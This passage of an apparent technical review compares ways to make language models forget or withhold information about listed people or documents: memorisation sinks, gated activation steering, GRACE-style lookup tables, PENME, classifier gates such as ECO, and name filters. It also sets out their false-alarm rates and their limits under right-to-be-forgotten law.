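Ghosal and colleagues tried to avoid entanglement by changing the original training. They first had the repeated stories update only a reserved set of neurons, much like selective gradient masking for biology. The model learned more slowly, because its general neurons never learned from the repeated stories. Removing the reserved neurons also hurt its performance on other text, because the general neurons had learned while the reserved ones were active and had come to depend on their output.

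Their alternative, called *memorisation sinks*, lets every document update a shared 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer. The other 30% form a pool, and each document's identification number determines which 30% of the pool is active when that document appears. What the model learns from many documents builds up in the shared neurons. Details specific to one document tend to fade there as the model trains on other text, but they last in the pool neurons assigned to that document, which other documents overwrite less often. Because the combination of active pool neurons keeps changing, the shared neurons are also less likely to depend on any of them.

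After training, Ghosal and colleagues deleted the whole pool. In the small model, the loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about 66% of its level in a model that hadn't memorised them. The loss on new stories was close to that of a normally trained model. They repeated the experiment with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on one and two billion tokens of mostly web text. Deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap between the loss on memorised stories and the loss on new ones. Some of the gap remained, so some trace of training would probably still be detectable.

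The developer doesn't need to know in advance which documents a court will list, which is a major advantage over reserving neurons for a chosen subject. But every copy of a document must have the same number from the start of training. The method still worked when 10% of the numbers for repeated documents were wrong, but it was much worse at isolating memorised text when 50% were wrong. Lightly edited copies of an article could cause such errors if the developer failed to recognise them as the same document.

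The experiments deleted memorised details of every document at once. Deleting only those of the listed documents would be harder, because documents share pool neurons. If each document uses a random 30% of the pool, ten documents together use 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, of it. Removing ten listed documents would therefore also erase nearly all the memorised detail of the unlisted ones. A developer could give each document a smaller share, but each could use only about 0.035% of the pool if three hundred documents were to cover no more than a tenth of it. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test shares that small.

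## Testing for a listed item first and acting only then

Memorisation sinks only help developers who haven't trained their model yet. An operator with a finished model can leave its knowledge in place and intervene only when a text concerns someone on the list. A test, or *gate*, computes a score from the text or from the model's activations. If the score is above a threshold, the operator intervenes, for example by adding a steering vector or returning "I don't know".

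With a probe direction w, a threshold t and a steering vector v, the rule is

h′ = h + αv if w·h > t, and h′ = h otherwise.

The probe and the steering are each linear, but steering only when the probe's score passes a threshold is not. A linear operation changes an activation halfway between two others by the average of their changes. Suppose the judge's activation scores above the threshold and receives the full αv, while the activation for the judge's brother scores below it and receives nothing. A linear operation would add half of αv to the activation halfway between them, but the gated rule adds either all of αv or none of it.

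The threshold also makes side effects all-or-nothing. A ROME edit with an overlap of 0.3 moves the brother's value 30% as far as the judge's. A gated change doesn't affect the brother unless the test wrongly flags him, in which case it affects him fully. The edit itself no longer has to spare similar people, as long as the test doesn't flag them.

### Steering with a condition

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, test for a concept, such as harmful requests, before steering the model. Their method, CAST, compares the activation with a *condition vector* c and adds a refusal vector only if the similarity passes a threshold. To find c, they use example prompts that do and don't match the concept. They average the activations over each prompt, centre the averages, and take the direction along which they vary most. A search then picks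 the layer and threshold that best separate the two kinds of prompt.

The test of CAST used 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. With CAST, Qwen 1.5 refused 90.7% of the harmful prompts, up from 45.8%, and 2.2% of the harmless ones, up from 0%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 0.8 percentage points on OLMo and 1.4 on Hermes 2 Pro. The harmless prompts were general instructions, so few of them closely resembled the harmful ones.

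In another experiment, Lee and colleagues made models refuse everything outside one category. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, and generally worked better the further a category's meaning was from the others. Fifty people chosen at random are no further in meaning from everyone else than any other fifty. CAST's method of finding c would probably fail on them too, because the direction of greatest variation would reflect something like profession or nationality instead of membership in the list. An operator would need a separate condition vector for each person, which CAST allows because it can join several conditions with "or".

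*MLLMEraser* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a gate on a target closer to a list, a set of invented people that an image-and-text model had learned. The method adds λWPh to each activation h. The matrix P removes the directions that the retained people's activations use, as in AlphaEdit. The matrix W, fitted by least squares, should map every listed person's activation to the same steering vector d.

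Because the target d is the same for everyone, the solution reduces to WPh = (u·h)d for a single vector u. MLLMEraser is therefore a linear probe whose score sets the strength of the steering. It has no threshold, so the operation stays linear and can steer people partially. If the brother is missing from the retained data and scores 0.8 where the judge scores 1, he is steered 80% as strongly as the judge.

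The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly when 5% of the people were on the list.

| Method | Listed people | Listed people, altered questions and pictures | Retained people | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.20 | 68.80 | 66.20 | 78.33 |
| Steering every input | 15.20 | 7.20 | 13.29 | 4.05 |
| MLLMEraser | 19.20 | 38.40 | 65.86 | 78.32 |

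Ungated steering ruined the model's answers about everyone, and the gate prevented almost all of that damage. But the score for retained people is weak evidence because Ding and colleagues fitted the gate to leave those people's activations unchanged. The celebrities are a better test, but a model may easily distinguish real celebrities from invented people.

In the second column, steering every input cut accuracy on altered questions and pictures to 7.20%, so the steering vector itself works on them. Accuracy was 38.40% with the gate, which missed some of these inputs, presumably because u·h was lower when the wording or picture changed.

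### Lookup tables with a radius around each key

Some knowledge editors store each correction in a table instead of changing the model's weights. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) attaches such a table to one layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation entering the layer for the corrected prompt, and the value is a vector trained to produce the right answer. For each new prompt, GRACE finds the key nearest to the prompt's activation. If the activation is within that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value.

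GRACE adds a correction in one of three ways:

1. If the new activation is further from the nearest key than that key's radius plus a default radius, GRACE creates a new entry.
2. If it is closer and the nearest entry already gives the desired answer, GRACE enlarges that entry's radius.
3. If it is closer but the answers differ, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

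Merging entries saves space. In one experiment, Hartvigsen and colleagues stored 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model in 137 entries. But merging is risky for a list of people, because every listed person has the same desired answer, "I don't know". Entries for similar people would merge into larger balls, which could take in unlisted people. The operator could prevent some of this by also storing the listed man's brother, with correct answers about him. GRACE would then put the boundary midway between the two men.

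If all activations have length one, testing whether an activation h is close to a key k is equivalent to applying a linear probe. The squared distance between them is 2 − 2h·k, so h lies within a radius ε of k exactly when h·k is greater than 1 − ε²/2. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out this equivalence in *Stealth edits to large language models*. It makes GRACE's table a union of detectors like the one described earlier.

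They also prove that a randomly chosen prompt has a probability of at most 2^(−(1+n)/2) of falsely setting off a given entry. The n is the *intrinsic dimension* of the activations, which is high when two random prompts rarely have activations close together. This limit is about 0.1% when n is 19 and about one in 50,000 when n is 30. In the middle and later layers of the three models tested, almost no other prompts set off an entry.

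However, the theorem covers only random prompts, and a prompt about the brother is not random. Sutton and colleagues also wanted each correction to affect only one exact prompt, while an operator has to catch every way of asking about the judge.

### Lookalike prompts

A wider radius catches more rewordings but also more unrelated prompts. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, found that prompts with similar words often have closer representations than prompts with the same meaning. For example, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can be closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". In the second layer of Llama 2, the unrelated prompt was closer than the rewording in 11% of cases. In those cases, any radius wide enough to catch the rewording also catches the unrelated prompt.

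The PENME method trains a small nonlinear network to move rewordings closer together and lookalikes further apart, then applies the radius to the network's output. The table gives results for Llama 2 after 2,000 edits from CounterFact. SERAC is an older method that uses separate models to determine whether a stored correction applies.

| Method | Lookalike prompts left unchanged | Rewordings caught |
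|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| SERAC | 37.2% | 65.1% |
| PENME | 86.9% | 90.6% |
| PENME, network trained on other facts | 87.1% | 81.8% |

GRACE left the answers to the lookalikes unchanged only because its radius was so small that it matched almost nothing except the original prompts. PENME matched most rewordings but changed the answers to about 13% of the lookalikes. Many of those lookalikes repeat the original question with a different subject, as a question about the brother would. The last row is more relevant to a growing list because the operator could add a person without retraining the network.

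The radius can also make a table far too broad. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) runs GRACE with cosine distance and an initial radius of 1.0. If cosine distance means one minus the cosine, this radius covers every activation less than 90 degrees from the key. The brother, with a cosine of 0.8, would be well inside it.

These editors also store entries by prompt rather than by person, so questions about the judge's birthplace and career need separate entries, and different wordings of the same question may too. Rizwan and colleagues report that GRACE needed 1,682 entries for 300 CounterFact facts. Reading the key at the end of the person's name, as ROME does, should require fewer entries.

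### Features as switches

Features from a sparse autoencoder can also serve as a gate, so that the operator makes the change only when a listed person's features are active. Tian and colleagues did this for image generators, after training an autoencoder on both the listed and the retained names. The usual kind of feature is zero until a weighted sum of the model's activations passes a threshold, so it is a linear probe whose direction comes from unlabelled data.

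An autoencoder is trained before anyone writes the list, so it may have no feature for a retired judge on that list. Its features can also be too broad, like the first-name features Munigety found in GPT-2. An operator who has labelled examples can probably detect mentions of the judge better with a trained probe than with autoencoder features or single neurons.

### Classifiers and name filters outside the model

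The test can use a separate classifier instead of the model's activations. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a smaller language model to classify prompts. If it flags one, their method, ECO, distorts the numbers that represent each token before the main model processes them. The main model never changes, so the same approach worked on 100 models with 0.5 to 236 billion parameters.

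On TOFU's invented authors, the classifier raised no false alarms, and the model's general performance didn't fall. ECO also preserved knowledge closely related to the concepts it targeted. After it removed economics, law and physics from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on jurisprudence stayed at 74.1%, whereas RMU lowered it to 37.0%.

The perfect score on TOFU is weaker evidence about a large population. With 20 authors on the list, the other 180 have 3,600 questions between them. If the questions were independent, zero errors would rule out a false-alarm rate above about 0.08% with 95% confidence. But questions about the same author are not independent, and counting authors instead rules out only rates above about 1.7%. The classifier was also trained on these 180 authors, so the result doesn't cover people outside its training data.

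*GUARD* (2025) trains a small nonlinear classifier on the main model's own activations, averaged over the prompt. This classifier also made no errors on its benchmarks' original questions, and it recognised reworded ones. Both results suggest that a trained classifier can separate a short list of people from a known group of others, but neither shows how it would treat a stranger with the judge's name.

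The simplest test is to search the text for the name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". Its replies broke off with an error message, which suggests that a filter outside the model was stopping them. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. Other names still stopped its replies, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and David Faber. OpenAI didn't publish its reasons for each name, but Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 over ChatGPT's false statements about him.

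A filter like this affects everyone with the same name, so the one for David Faber also stopped the model from writing about David Fabers who had never complained to OpenAI. Granting the chemist's request would likewise stop the model from writing about the dentist who shares the chemist's name.

### Fifty tests at once

Suppose an operator runs 50 tests, one for each person, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of mentions of unlisted people. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one test misfires on a given mention is

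1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%.

With 300 listed documents, the same rate per test gives about 26%.

Most alarms would then be false. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a listed person and the tests catch 90% of those. Out of a million prompts, they would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 49,000, so about 98% of alarms would be false.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If several tests misfire on the same mentions, the total is lower than 4.9%. But the errors may also fall on the same people every time. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every unlisted person loses one answer in 1,000, which few would notice, or that one unlisted person in 1,000 loses every answer. Shared names and strong resemblance cause errors that repeatedly affect the same people, so an operator should count the people a test affects as well as the prompts.

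### Aliases, shared names and descriptions

A name filter misses the chemist's maiden name unless the operator adds it. A test on activations may catch more of these variants, since Yona and colleagues found that entity cells in one model still responded to many aliases and misspellings.

Two people who share a name are easier to tell apart if the test runs at the end of the prompt rather than at the name. Even if the model's activations at the name are identical for the chemist and the dentist, a later phrase such as "her work on polymers" can separate them. If the whole prompt is "Who is" followed by the name, no test can determine which one the user means, and the operator has to choose between revealing information about the chemist and blocking answers about the dentist.

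People are harder still to detect when a text identifies them only by description. The answer to "Who presided over the harbour trial?" is a judge whose name isn't in the prompt, so a name filter on prompts would miss the judge. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, notes that CAST checks its condition only while the model processes the prompt, so it wouldn't react when the name appeared in the answer. An output filter would catch the name there. But if the question is "Where did the judge in the harbour trial study?", the name may appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

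Only a test on the model's internal activations could detect that case, and only if the model identifies the judge as an intermediate step. Such a test may be possible, because the network that Du and colleagues trained on invented people represented the intermediate person in a two-step question. Lookup tables seem poorly suited to this. Hartvigsen and colleagues warn that edits made this way stay isolated, so correcting a model's answer about the latest pandemic would not change its answer about the previous one.

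### What remains in the model

The main objection to every method in this section is that the knowledge stays in the model. Orsingher and colleagues argue that a temporary change to activations conflicts with the purpose of the right to be forgotten. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the gate. Suppressed knowledge can also resurface while the gate is in place, so passing tests doesn't guarantee that the model will never reveal it.

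A gate also has to keep using the list, while an unlearned model no longer needs a record of who was removed. Anyone with access to the gate can enter names and see which ones trigger it, and fixed refusals would let ordinary users do the same. ECO partly avoids this by tuning its distortion so that answers resemble those of a model that never learned about the person. On TOFU, the test that compares the two models detected almost no difference between them.

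Some purposes require only controlled behaviour. Liu and colleagues aim for what they call weak unlearning, which concerns only the model's outputs, because they assume that users can send prompts but cannot access the weights. Most commercial chatbots work this way. A gate is also practical for a list that changes. The operator can add a person in minutes and, if someone withdraws a request, delete that entry without changing the others.

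Whether such a gate is enough depends on what the operator has to achieve. CNIL accepts filters on a model's output as a remedy. An order like the one against Suno, which concerns imitations of six songs, might also be met by controlling what the model produces. In the OpenAI case, however, the Munich court treated the memorised lyrics inside the model as a reproduction, and a gate does not remove them.
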